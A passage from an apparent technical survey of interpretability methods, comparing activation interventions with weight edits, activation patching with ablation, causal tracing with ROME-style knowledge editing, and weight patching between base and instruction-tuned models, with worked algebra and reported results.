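The masks that test a parameter decomposition multiply weights, but each token position has its own mask. Multiplying the part $uv^\top$ by a mask $m$ at one position gives $m\,u\,(v\cdot h)$. Leaving the weights alone and multiplying the activation $v\cdot h$ by $m$ gives the same result, so this experiment could be called either a weight edit or an activation intervention. For a single component, simple algebra shows which activation interventions are equivalent to weight edits.

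As before, a component adds $Wc(x)$ to the residual stream. The table pairs common activation interventions with the weight edits that match them when the researcher intervenes at every position of every prompt.

| Activation intervention | Equivalent change to the parameters |
|---|---|
| Remove a direction $r$ (of length 1) from the component's activation | Replace $W$ with $W(I - rr^\top)$ |
| Set a neuron to zero | Delete its output weights $w$ |
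| Set a neuron to its average $\mu$ | Delete $w$ and add $\mu w$ to the bias |
| Add a constant vector $z$ to the component's output | Add $z$ to the bias |
| Add the vector $u$, multiplied by $v\cdot c(x)$ | Replace $W$ with $W + uv^\top$ |
| Replace the activation with its value on a second prompt | None |

### Removing a feature

Suppose a head's activation has two coordinates. The first is large when the text is in French, and the second is large when the current word is plural. On a plural word in a French text, let

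$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $P$ projects onto the French direction. Removing that direction from the activation leaves $(0, 1)$, which $W$ turns into $(1, 1)$. Removing it from the matrix sets the first column of $W$ to zero, and the new matrix also turns $(3, 1)$ into $(1, 1)$. This works for any projection because matrix multiplication is associative:

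$$W\big((I-P)\,c\big) = \big(W(I-P)\big)\,c$$

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) extends this equality to the rest of the model. The model computes $c(x)$ before $W$ acts on it, so editing $W$ doesn't change $c(x)$. Both interventions therefore add the same vector to the stream, and everything downstream receives the same input. The equality also holds if the researcher projects a direction out of the component's output, since $(I-Q)(Wc) = ((I-Q)W)c$.

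If the researcher projects out the French feature only at the last position, the two interventions differ, because the earlier positions keep the feature and attention heads in later layers can still read it there.

Removing a feature from the whole residual stream takes more work, because many components may write it. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) describes how to do this by editing weights, using a direction linked to a personality trait. The researcher projects this direction out of every matrix that writes to the stream, namely the attention and MLP output matrices and the token and positional embeddings. Any biases that write to the stream need the same treatment. The matching activation intervention removes the direction from each of these contributions. Projecting the stream only once, for example after layer 10, is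 a different experiment, because layers 1 to 10 will already have used the feature and layer 11 can write it back.

### Constants and biases

An earlier example had a neuron whose activation was 11 for Italian landmarks and 9 for French ones. Mean ablation sets it to 10 on every input, so the neuron always adds $10w$ to the stream. The researcher can get the same result by deleting $w$ and adding $10w$ to the layer's bias. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, states the general rule for a neuron fixed at any constant $k$:

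$$W' = W \text{ without column } w, \qquad b' = b + k\,w$$

Zero ablation is the case $k = 0$. Engineers use the same identity to shrink networks. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) removes the MLP neurons whose activations vary least and folds their averages into the next layer's bias. The two interventions are equivalent only when the replacement value is a single constant. Some researchers use a separate average for each position or sentence template, and one bias can't represent all those values.

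Mean ablation changes the output by $(\mu - a)\,w$, where $a$ is the neuron's usual activation, $\mu$ is its mean and $w$ is the neuron's outgoing weights. The average squared change is therefore the variance of $a$ times the squared length of $w$, so it depends on the weights as well as the activation. In a network with ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, a researcher can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10. The network still computes the same function, but activations of 11 and 9 become 110 and 90, and their variance is 100 times as large. Asiaee rescaled neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100 and then chose which neurons to keep. Sets chosen by variance overlapped across equivalent networks about as little as random sets would (0.35, against about 0.33 by chance), while choosing by variance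 times squared output weights gave the same set every time.

In the basic form of steering, a researcher also adds a constant, changing a model's style or behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its activations. *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that this is the same as changing a bias.

### Rank-one edits as activations

A rank-one edit changes the component's output to

$$(W + uv^\top)\,c(x) = Wc(x) + u\,\big(v\cdot c(x)\big)$$

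Like the ROME edit, this edit adds $u$ in proportion to the match with $v$. If $v$ is the French direction and $u$ promotes formal wording, the edited model becomes more formal in French and hardly changes on other text. A researcher could reproduce the edit without changing the weights by computing $v\cdot c(x)$ at every position and adding that multiple of $u$.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) fine-tunes Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of step-by-step reasoning, with a rank-one addition to each attention and MLP matrix. At a given token, the contribution of each addition depends on a single number, $v\cdot c(x)$, so the paper can record these numbers and study them as activations.

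The same reasoning covers any edit to an output matrix. Changing $W$ to $W'$ is equivalent to adding $(W'-W)\,c(x)$ to the stream at every position. The effect of an edit further upstream, such as one to $W_1$ or to a head's query matrix, passes through a nonlinear function first, so the matching change in activations is not a linear function of the edited matrix's input. For small changes it is approximately linear. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses this approximation to choose where in the model to steer. Its method trained 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2% to 0.9% of full fine-tuning's accuracy, but the approximation may fail when the changes are large, according to the paper.

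### Why no fixed edit reproduces a patch

Any edit to an output matrix thus has an activation counterpart, but many activation interventions have no counterpart in the weights. Suppose the receiving prompt is "The Colosseum is in", the component's activation there is $f$, and a researcher replaces it with $g$, its value on "The Louvre is in". For this one pair of prompts, a rank-one edit does the same job at the patched position:

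$$W' = W + \frac{W(g-f)\,f^\top}{\|f\|^2} \qquad\text{so that}\qquad W'f = Wg$$

Now suppose the researcher repeats the experiment with "The Prado is in" as the second prompt. The receiving prompt hasn't changed, so the activation is still $f$, but $W'f$ must now equal a different vector. A matrix maps $f$ to only one vector, so no single edit can reproduce both patches. The output of a patch depends on the second prompt, which the edited model never receives.

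Giving each receiving prompt a single partner avoids this contradiction but doesn't make the patch equivalent to a weight edit. If the receiving activations are linearly independent, one matrix can satisfy $W'f_i = Wg_i$ for all of them, but that matrix also applies to every other prompt. For example, if the receiving activations are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, with partners $g_1$ and $g_2$, then a third prompt with activation $(1,1)$ must produce $Wg_1 + Wg_2$, whatever its own partner is. A patch has an exact weight version only when the replacement is the same for every prompt and position, because the replacement is then a constant that can go into the bias.

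Research on in-context learning, the ability of models to pick up a task from their prompt, shows how much a fixed edit loses in practice. Earlier text in a prompt affects the MLP at a given token by changing the input it receives from attention. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) calculates the edit to the MLP's first matrix that would replace that text. The formula above gives this edit, where $f$ is the MLP's input without the earlier text and $g$ is its input with it. This is the smallest edit that works, and it leaves the matrix's output unchanged for any input orthogonal to $f$. In a real transformer block, the earlier text also affects the residual stream directly, so a bias has to change as well. In a 10-layer transformer trained on regression problems, the edited model without the text matched the original model with it to about one part in a million.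 *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to blocks like those in Google's Gemma models.

The edit depends on $f$, and therefore on the token the model is processing. Innocenti and Achour (2025) show in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* that each position in a sequence needs a different edit. Dherin and colleagues conclude that in general no single fixed edit can represent a piece of text exactly.

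Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, looked for the best fixed approximation. They ran Gemma 3 1B on examples of a task with and without the instruction, then went through the layers choosing the one edit that came closest, in least squares, to all the exact ones. The bias part of the solution is the average difference between activations with and without the instruction, which is how researchers usually compute steering vectors. The edited model then did the tasks with no instruction:

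| Task | Original model with instruction | Edited model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply a list of numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translate a word from Spanish | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Translate a word from French | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Look up one of 32 invented pairs | 100% | 91% |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

A fixed edit can therefore substitute well for some instructions and poorly for others. For the invented pairs, accuracy also fell considerably when the question's wording differed from that used to compute the edit.

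### Contrast and level

Patching and ablation can also disagree about how much a component matters. Khemais derives the size of the disagreement in an idealised model, where the residual stream is a base term plus a sum of contributions from separate components:

$$F(x) = F_0(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,v_i$$

Component $i$ always writes in the direction $v_i$, and its *level* $\alpha_i(x)$ depends on the input. A linear readout $s(x)$, such as the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", decides the answer by its sign. Let $\beta_i$ be the amount by which one unit of $v_i$ moves the readout. On a receiving prompt $B$, with patches from a donor prompt $A$, the readout changes by

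$$\text{patch: } \beta_i\big(\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B)$$

Ablation removes a component's activation on one prompt, so it measures the effect of that activation. Patching also adds the component's activation from a second prompt, so it measures the effect of the difference between the two.

Khemais constructs a case in which this changes the conclusion. Two components each have a level of −0.5 on the receiving prompt and 1 on the donor, $\beta$ is 1 for both, and the readout on the receiving prompt is −1.

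| Intervention on the receiving prompt | Readout | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | original |
| Patch either component | −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5 | flipped |
| Ablate either component | −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 | original |
| Patch both | 2 | flipped |
| Ablate both | 0 | undecided |

Each component looks sufficient to change the answer, but neither looks necessary to keep it. When one component is damaged, the other still contributes its −0.5. Nothing in this model compensates for the damage, although researchers often explain this pattern that way.

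The opposite can also happen. If a component has a level of −3 on both prompts and the readout is still −1, patching the component changes nothing because the contrast is zero, but ablating it raises the readout to 2 and flips the answer. So the effect of one intervention sets no upper or lower limit on the effect of the other.

The two tests disagree because activation patching takes its replacement value from a second prompt. Khemais presents the disagreement as a difference between activation patching and weight ablation. But setting either component's activation to zero would also give −0.5, as his result on projections implies, so editing the weights does not cause the disagreement. The tests agree when the value from the second prompt is zero.

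### Two ablations with opposite errors

To check these results, Khemais trained five small transformers on a lookup task. Each prompt lists three pairs of symbols and ends with a marker and one more symbol. After one marker, the network must give that symbol's partner. After the other, the symbol is in code, and the network must decode it with a fixed substitution before looking it up. The network can make a recognisable error on each type of prompt, by decoding a plain symbol or taking a coded one literally. Khemais used patching to find the heads and MLPs that carry the difference between the two types. He then projected out of their weights the few directions along which their activations differed most.

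For single components, projecting the activation and editing the weights gave readouts within 0.0000077 logits of each other, where a typical readout was 4 to 8 logits. The two operations are algebraically equivalent in this case, so the agreement mainly confirms that the code is right. Estimating the directions from different data for one of the two interventions raised the gap to as much as 6.6 logits.

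In another network trained on the task, the search found a single important site, the output of the first layer's MLP. Patching it flipped 85% of answers and moved the readout by a median of 1.04 times the full difference between the prompts. Ablating the weights behind the same output left 57% of the affected prompts correct. Nearly all the errors were literal readings of coded symbols, so the ablation had impaired decoding but left the lookup intact. This fits the distinction between contrast and level, but Khemais doesn't report the site's levels, so we can't tell whether they explain the gap between the patching and ablation results.

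The result was stranger in one of the five networks. Removing one direction from one head made this network decode plain symbols 93% of the time, while it still got 96% of coded prompts right. Removing directions from both that head and the MLP in its layer instead made the network take coded symbols literally 98% of the time, while it got more than 99% of plain prompts right. A researcher might conclude from the first ablation alone that the head prevents decoding, or from the second alone that the head and the MLP carry it out.

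In the idealised model, two complete removals can't give conflicting results like this. Suppose the readout is 5 on one prompt and −1 on its partner. If an ablation lowers the first by 3 and raises the second by 3, both end at 2, the average of the original readouts, and the model treats both prompts as the first type. Khemais proves that the two readouts meet at their average exactly when the ablation shifts them by equal and opposite amounts and no difference between them remains. Any two ablations that meet these conditions must produce the same error, because the average doesn't depend on which components the researcher removed.

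So at least one of the two ablations must have broken a condition, and the measurements show that the larger one did. Its shifts were out of balance by 6.3 logits, while the average readout was 4.2. The theorem can explain the reversal, but we could seldom have used it to predict the outcome. Across 39 sets of components, the conditions held closely enough to guarantee the result for 10% of prompt pairs, while both prompts ended up on the predicted side in 44.5%.

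### A head and the MLP that reads it

In the idealised model, a researcher can delete one component's contribution without changing the others. This fails in a transformer even within a single layer, because the MLP's input includes the output of that layer's attention heads.

Suppose the stream at the MLP's input is a single number, 3, of which a head supplied 1, and the MLP adds $\max(0, r-2)$ for an input $r$. The MLP adds 1, so the stream ends at 4. Subtracting the head's 1 from this final value predicts 3. But without the head, the MLP's input is 2, so the MLP adds nothing and the stream ends at 2. The actual result differs from the prediction by −1, which is the interaction between the head and the MLP. Removing only the MLP gives 3 by either calculation, because the head comes before the MLP and its output doesn't change.

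Khemais writes the interaction as

$$\Delta = (I-Q)\big[g(r-\eta) - g(r)\big] \approx -(I-Q)\,Dg(r)\,\eta$$

where $g$ is the normalisation followed by the MLP, $\eta$ is what the ablation removes from the head's output, $Q$ is the projection that the ablation removes from the MLP's output, and $Dg$ is the matrix of first derivatives of $g$. The error of the approximation is at most a constant times $\|\eta\|^2$. He sometimes calls the interaction itself second-order, but that applies only to this error. The main term is proportional to $\eta$, so halving what the ablation removes roughly halves the interaction.

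This interaction does not distinguish activation interventions from weight edits either. If a researcher sets the head's activation to zero and lets the MLP recompute, the stream ends at 2, as it does after the weight edit. It ends at 3 only if the researcher holds the MLP's output at its original value. Likewise, when a researcher ablates several components together, the two methods agree if each projection acts on the value computed during the altered run, and can differ if some values come from the original run.

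Khemais then tested whether the size of the interaction predicts when the idealised model fails. For 14 ablations, he measured the interaction as the largest error in the predicted readout and compared it with how well the model predicted the edited network's answers. The successes all had errors below 6.8 logits and the failures all had errors above 9.9, which suggested a threshold. He fixed the threshold and applied it to all 39 possible sets of components, 25 of them new. Nine sets violated it, including three of the original 14, which he had measured again on fresh prompts. Some predictions succeeded with errors as large as 10.4 logits, and others failed with errors as small as 4.5. He withdrew the threshold and kept the weaker claim that larger interactions go with worse predictions (a rank correlation of −0.83). This is a modest finding, since larger errors in the logits naturally change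 more answers.

The correlation was −0.90 in a second task, where a smaller network had to look up pairs in both directions. Enlarging an ablation again reversed the error, but on only two of the 60 prompt pairs.

### From synthetic tasks to a pretrained model

All these networks had three or four layers and a vocabulary of at most 14 symbols. The main five also lacked the final normalisation that most language models have, so their readouts were exactly linear, as the theory assumes. Khemais's companion paper, *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), tests an ordinary pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on the indirect object task. For each of five pairs of names, he searched all the heads and MLPs for a set of up to six whose patches together restored the right answer. One head, in layer 25, appeared in all five sets.

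He then zeroed the outputs of each set. The recovery column in the table gives the share of the difference between the two prompts that patching restored. The next column gives the share that remained after ablation.

| Names | Recovery by patching | Difference left after ablation | Gap between patching and ablation effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Alice, Bob | 0.96 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
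| Sarah, Tom | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.55 |
| Anna, Mike | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Lucy, Sam | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.22 |

For Anna and Mike, patching six components restored the whole difference, but removing the same six left three quarters of it. The model can evidently tell the two prompts apart without them. The last column is weaker evidence, because Khemais measured the patch on one prompt of each pair and the ablation on the other. The theorem compares patching and ablation on the same prompt and doesn't predict how large the gap in the table should be.

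Three of the five sets contained both a head and an MLP, but never in the same layer, so they don't test the formula for the interaction either. The effect of ablating such a pair together differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7% to 33% of their combined size.

The paper also splits the idealised model's error into a part that arises within each ablated layer and a remainder that arises between layers. In the small networks, when ablations spanned several layers, the median remainder was about twice the median within-layer part (0.59 logits to 0.31), and the two often partly cancelled. Khemais has an exact expression for the remainder when an ablation affects two layers, but no useful limit on its size. For now, the only way to find the effect of editing components in several layers is to make the edit and run the model.

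## Whether activation tests find the weights that matter

A component's output $Wc(x)$ depends on its own weights and on everything upstream that helped produce $c(x)$. If restoring this output restores the answer "Rome", the clean output must carry information that the model needs for the answer, but the weights that supplied the information could be in an earlier layer. Meng and colleagues used an activation test called causal tracing to choose which layers ROME and MEMIT should edit, so they assumed that the weights supplying the information are at least close to the outputs carrying it.

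### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of denoising that uses random noise instead of a second prompt. For example, a competent model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". A researcher adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings, so the model usually no longer predicts "Seattle". The researcher then restores the clean activation at one position in one layer.

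The *indirect effect* of the restored activation is the probability it wins back:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

Doing this for every position and layer produces a map of the effects. Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, with the peak at layer 15. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring activations in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model is about to give its answer there.

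These figures don't show whether the MLPs retrieve the fact or just pass it on, so the researchers restored the residual stream at the subject's last token while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed made no such difference. It seems that the clean stream in a low layer identifies the Space Needle, but the model needs the middle MLPs to get from there to Seattle. This is the best evidence from tracing that the middle MLPs do more than relay information, but it applies to them as a group, not to any one layer's weights.

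### How precisely tracing picks out a place

Meng and colleagues restored the MLP outputs of several adjacent layers together, so each MLP effect they plotted is for a window of layers. Zhang and Nanda compared this joint effect with the sum of the effects from restoring each MLP in the window separately. In GPT-2 XL, using noise to corrupt the input and probabilities to measure the effect, as in the original experiment, they found that the peak from joint restoration was 1.40 times as high as the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five layers and 1.59 times for ten. When they restored single layers, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak.

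Measuring probabilities can produce some of this exaggeration. Suppose that restoring any one of three layers raises the logit of "Seattle" by 2, and that its probability in the noisy run is 0.25%. Restoring one layer raises the probability to 1.8%, so the gains from three separate restorations add up to less than 5 points. Restoring all three together raises the logit by 6 and the probability to 50%. But probability can't be the whole reason, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the sum of the separate effects across the metrics and corruption methods that Zhang and Nanda tried. They suggest that restoring a window also prevents neighbouring layers from writing corrupted information into the stream, which they still do after a single restoration. Several layers may also carry out one step together that none can do alone. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single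 layers and using windows only when the single effects are small.

Which token looks important also depends partly on how researchers corrupt the prompt and score the result. When they added noise to the subject and measured probabilities, the total effect of the MLPs at the subject's last token was 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens. With logit differences, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. When they replaced the subject with a different one instead, the ratio was 4.33 with probabilities and 1.22 with logit differences.

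The layer that tracing identifies for a fact can change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that tracing pointed to layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". A similar change of wording for the Space Needle moved the result from layer 18 to layer 14. These are only a few examples, and different wordings might make the model use the same stored fact at different depths. But ROME has to edit one layer, and tracing points to more than one for each of these facts.

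### Tracing and edit success in GPT-J

If tracing finds the weights that hold a fact, an edit should work best where that fact's tracing effect is largest. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to replace it with a false one at nine different layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28). They measured the success of an edit by

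$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}} - p_{\text{original}}}{1 - p_{\text{original}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it. They also expressed each tracing effect as a fraction. In one example, noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so restoring it to 0.462 would count as an effect of one half. They restored five adjacent MLPs at a time and took the largest effect across the prompt's tokens.

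At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13. Edits there worked very slightly *worse* on facts that tracing placed there. In most of the other layers the correlation was near zero. The researchers then fitted regressions to the results from all nine layers to see what predicts the rewrite score:

| Predictors | Variance in rewrite score explained |
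|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Knowing the tracing effect as well as the edited layer explains 0.1 percentage points more of the variance in editing success than knowing the layer alone. Many facts had their strongest tracing effects outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, but editing the usual layers still changed those facts.

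ROME's high success rate explains part of this result. It averaged a rewrite score of 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, layer 28. Layer choice probably explains so much of the variance mainly because edits at layer 28 were less successful. Scores at the other layers varied little, which left little for tracing to predict. Still, Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on paraphrases and neighbouring facts, and when they used GPT-2 XL, a second dataset and different window sizes. They also reached it when they replaced causal tracing with a method that sets activations to zero.

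This can be consistent with the finding of Meng and colleagues that tracing effects and edit success both peak in the middle layers. They compared averages over many facts, and two averages can peak in the same region without any connection at the level of single facts. For example, if an edit at layer 6 works on every fact, it works whether a fact's tracing effect peaks at layer 6 or layer 18. Their conjecture that any middle layer could store any fact even predicts something like this, but not that ROME would score above 96% at layers 1 and 25, well outside the middle.

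### Making the edit resemble the trace

Perhaps replacing a fact is simply the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks. For a prompt about where the Autonomous University of Madrid is, the tasks are:

| Task | Subject in the input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original task) | Normal | Raise the probability of "Sweden" |
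| Tracing reversal | Normal | Raise the probability of the answer the model gives under noise |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Lower the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact amplification | Normal | Raise the probability of "Spain" |
| Fact forcing | Noisy | Raise the probability of "Spain" |

They tried each task with ROME, with MEMIT over five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The choice of layer alone now explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It didn't help much even with erasing a fact, where knowing which weights hold the fact ought to be most useful.

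The relation was clearest in fact forcing with fine-tuning, where tracing added about 3 points, compared with 1.5 in the other experiments. The effect is small but statistically significant ($p < 0.0001$). The noisy input seems to be the reason, since changing the target answer, or lowering a probability instead of raising it, had made little difference in the other tasks. This is plausible because the edit must now supply the information that the noise removed, and a tracing effect measures how well a restored activation does the same. Even here, a researcher would do better to ignore the traces and always edit an early or middle layer.

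Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing have different aims. Tracing is used to find which activations carry the information when the model processes a prompt, while editing requires choosing which weights to change so that the model gives a different answer. An edit in one layer may override what other layers contribute. On this view, the results don't invalidate tracing, and they credit it with helping to reveal the role of MLPs at the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. But they also point out that a successful edit is then no further evidence for a localization claim. Their experiments cover short English factual prompts and two models with at most 6 billion parameters.

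If that reply is right, a tracing map can accurately describe how information moves through the model, but it isn't enough on its own to identify which weights hold a fact.

The relation may also vary between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers two models, LLaDA and Dream, that generate text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing effects and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked over a much wider range of layers. In both models, tracing agreed closely with gradient-based attribution and with the effects of knocking out MLPs, so agreement among localization methods doesn't guarantee that they have found the best layers to edit. These correlations compare layers, not individual facts, so the high figure for LLaDA doesn't contradict the GPT-J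 result.

### Models trained only on invented facts

In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained small models from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly which facts each model saw and how often. Nobody knows this for a model like GPT-J. In the simplest dataset, each of 120,000 subjects has one of 400 possible values for each of six relationships, assigned at random. Each fact is a triple of numbers, such as "subject 125, relationship 2, value 48", and subjects, relationships and values never share a token. A transformer with six layers and 31 million parameters learned to give the right value 95.4% of the time.

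The researchers then patched activations between prompts about different facts and measured the logit difference. The results looked much the same for all six relationships, even though the relationships were independent and the model could have stored each in a different layer. At the subject's position, the MLP in the first layer mattered most, while the later MLPs mattered near the end of the prompt. Among the attention layers, only the first restored the answer.

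Whether patching identified the best layer to edit depended on the editing method. ROME worked best in the first layer, as patching suggested. Fine-tuning could change a single fact through the MLP or attention weights of any one layer, with little other damage. When the researchers changed ten facts, fine-tuning the first MLP, the last MLP or the last attention layer preserved the most other facts, although patching at the subject's position had not suggested editing the last layer.

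The methods probably differ because ROME calculates a target for the MLP output at the subject's last token, which is the same output that patching restores, while fine-tuning can change the answer by altering the computation at any position. So the agreement between patching and ROME may reflect what those two methods have in common more than where the model stores facts.

The best layers to edit also depend on what counts as success. In a second dataset, the value of one relationship determined the value of another. ROME changed the first value every time, but the second changed to match only 90% of the time. Iofinova and Alistarh also fine-tuned models to forget the first relationship. Depending on which layers they trained, the models either mostly forgot the second relationship too or almost entirely kept it.

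The researchers in this study have a complete list of what the model learned, but they don't know where it is stored. They can compare patching with editing, as Hase and colleagues did, but they can't check either method's results against the true location.

### Copying weights from one model to another

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, test weights directly instead of activations. They copy the weights of one attention head or MLP neuron into a base model from a version that its developers fine-tuned to follow instructions. Keeping the prompt the same, they measure how much of the difference between the two models this removes.

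A single logit is a poor measure of whether a model is following an instruction such as "write your whole answer in capitals", because the model has to keep following it for many tokens. The researchers look for an internal signal instead. They run the tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, and take the average difference $v$ between the residual streams at one position. They do this at each layer and choose the one where adding $v$ is most successful in making the base model follow the instruction. Let $F(M, x)$ be the similarity between $v$ and the residual stream of model $M$ at that place, for prompt $x$. The weight-patching score of component $k$ is

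$$E_w(k) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{k},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},\, x) - F(M_{\text{base}},\, x)}\right]$$

where $M_{\text{base}}^{k}$ is the base model with the tuned model's weights for $k$ and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over prompts. If the similarity is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the tuned model and 0.35 after the copy, the component scores $0.15/0.6 = 0.25$. The activation score $E_a(k)$ has the same formula, except that the researchers leave the base model's weights alone and give $k$ the activation it has in the tuned model on the same prompt.

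We can see how the scores differ by writing $f_B$ and $f_T$ for what the component computes in the base and tuned models, and $r_B$ and $r_T$ for the inputs that reach it there. If the activation patch replaces the component's whole output, it changes that output by

$$f_T(r_T) - f_B(r_B) = \big[f_T(r_B) - f_B(r_B)\big] + \big[f_T(r_T) - f_T(r_B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the component's own new weights, which is all that copying the weights produces. The second is the effect of the different input from earlier components, which the activation patch also includes. A head that fine-tuning didn't change can therefore have a high activation score if it passes on a new signal from earlier components, but its weight-patching score is zero.

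On Sun and colleagues' task of answering in English capitals, the highest activation scores belonged mostly to heads in the middle layers and nearby neurons, while the highest weight-patching scores belonged to neurons in shallow layers. Ablating a few of the top heads from the activation ranking sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. The top shallow neurons from the weight ranking had a larger effect in both tests. Sun and colleagues interpret these neurons as probable sources of the instruction signal and the heads as components that collect and relay it.

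To test whether the two groups are connected, they started from the 20 heads with the highest activation scores and searched upstream for the neurons that supply each one. They then calculated how many of these neurons weight patching had also identified. These are the averages over six instruction-following tasks:

| Model | Head with most overlap | Average of top 5 heads | Average of all 20 heads |
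|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54.2% | 49.3% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.2% | 49.5% | 34.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 50.5% | 36.5% |

The overlap varied widely by task. In the 3B model, the best head reached 77.5% for capitals, while the average over all 20 heads was 24.6% for avoiding commas. These figures are weaker evidence than they appear because the two lists aren't independent. The upstream search scores each neuron by multiplying the change in its weights by a gradient, and the researchers screen neurons for weight patching with the same kind of product, so neurons that changed a lot in fine-tuning will tend to rank highly in both lists. A comparison with neurons that changed equally but are unrelated to the task would show how much of the overlap this explains.

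The gradient screening is necessary because exact weight patching is slow. Exact patching took about 20 days of computing for the neurons of the 13B model, while the gradient approximation took 28 seconds. The two methods agreed on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the 3B model but on only 49% in the 13B model.

### Sources relative to a pair of models

Like denoising, weight patching can miss components that work only in combination. If the behaviour needs the new weights of two components at once, copying either one alone recovers none of it, so both score zero. Sun and colleagues found signs of joint effects among the shallow neurons. No single neuron accounted for the behaviour, but ablating a fairly small set of them made performance collapse abruptly.

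A more basic limitation is that the method needs two models that differ in the behaviour. If both models complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", the method can't find the weights behind the answer. Researchers could fine-tune a model on a new fact and use weight patching to see where fine-tuning stored it, but pretraining might have stored the same fact in different weights.

The same limitation affects what "source" means. Suppose the base model already has a neuron that detects a request for capitals, and fine-tuning only connects it to the parts that choose the output. The detector's weights are the same in both models, so it scores zero, while the new connection gets a high score and looks like the source. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a source depends on which two models are compared and on the choice of heads and neurons as units. So the claim that weights reveal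 sources while activations reveal relays holds for what fine-tuning added, but not for everything in the tuned model that produces the behaviour.

Within these limits, the method gives more detail than tracing an effect to a layer. Ranking neurons only by changes in their incoming weights reproduced much of the full ranking, far more than using only their outgoing weights did. This suggests that instruction tuning works more by changing when neurons become active than what they output. ROME edits only the outgoing weights, so the matrix that is convenient to edit may not be the one where training made the most useful changes.

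The researchers also copied the top 5% of heads and neurons from each ranking into the base model. Those chosen by weight patching consistently recovered more of the tuned model's performance. This is useful for transferring skills between models, but the comparison isn't neutral because the final test copies weights, as weight patching does.

### How far the weights can move

Researchers can also rank a model's weights without a second model, by measuring how much its predictions change when the weights change slightly. The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compared such measurements with ablation in Pythia-1B, an open model with 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs.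 The task was to predict the correct closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] (".

For a change $u$ to one component's weights, let $K(u)$ be the average KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. Now consider all the changes for which $K(u)$ stays below a small number $\epsilon$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly like

$$\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

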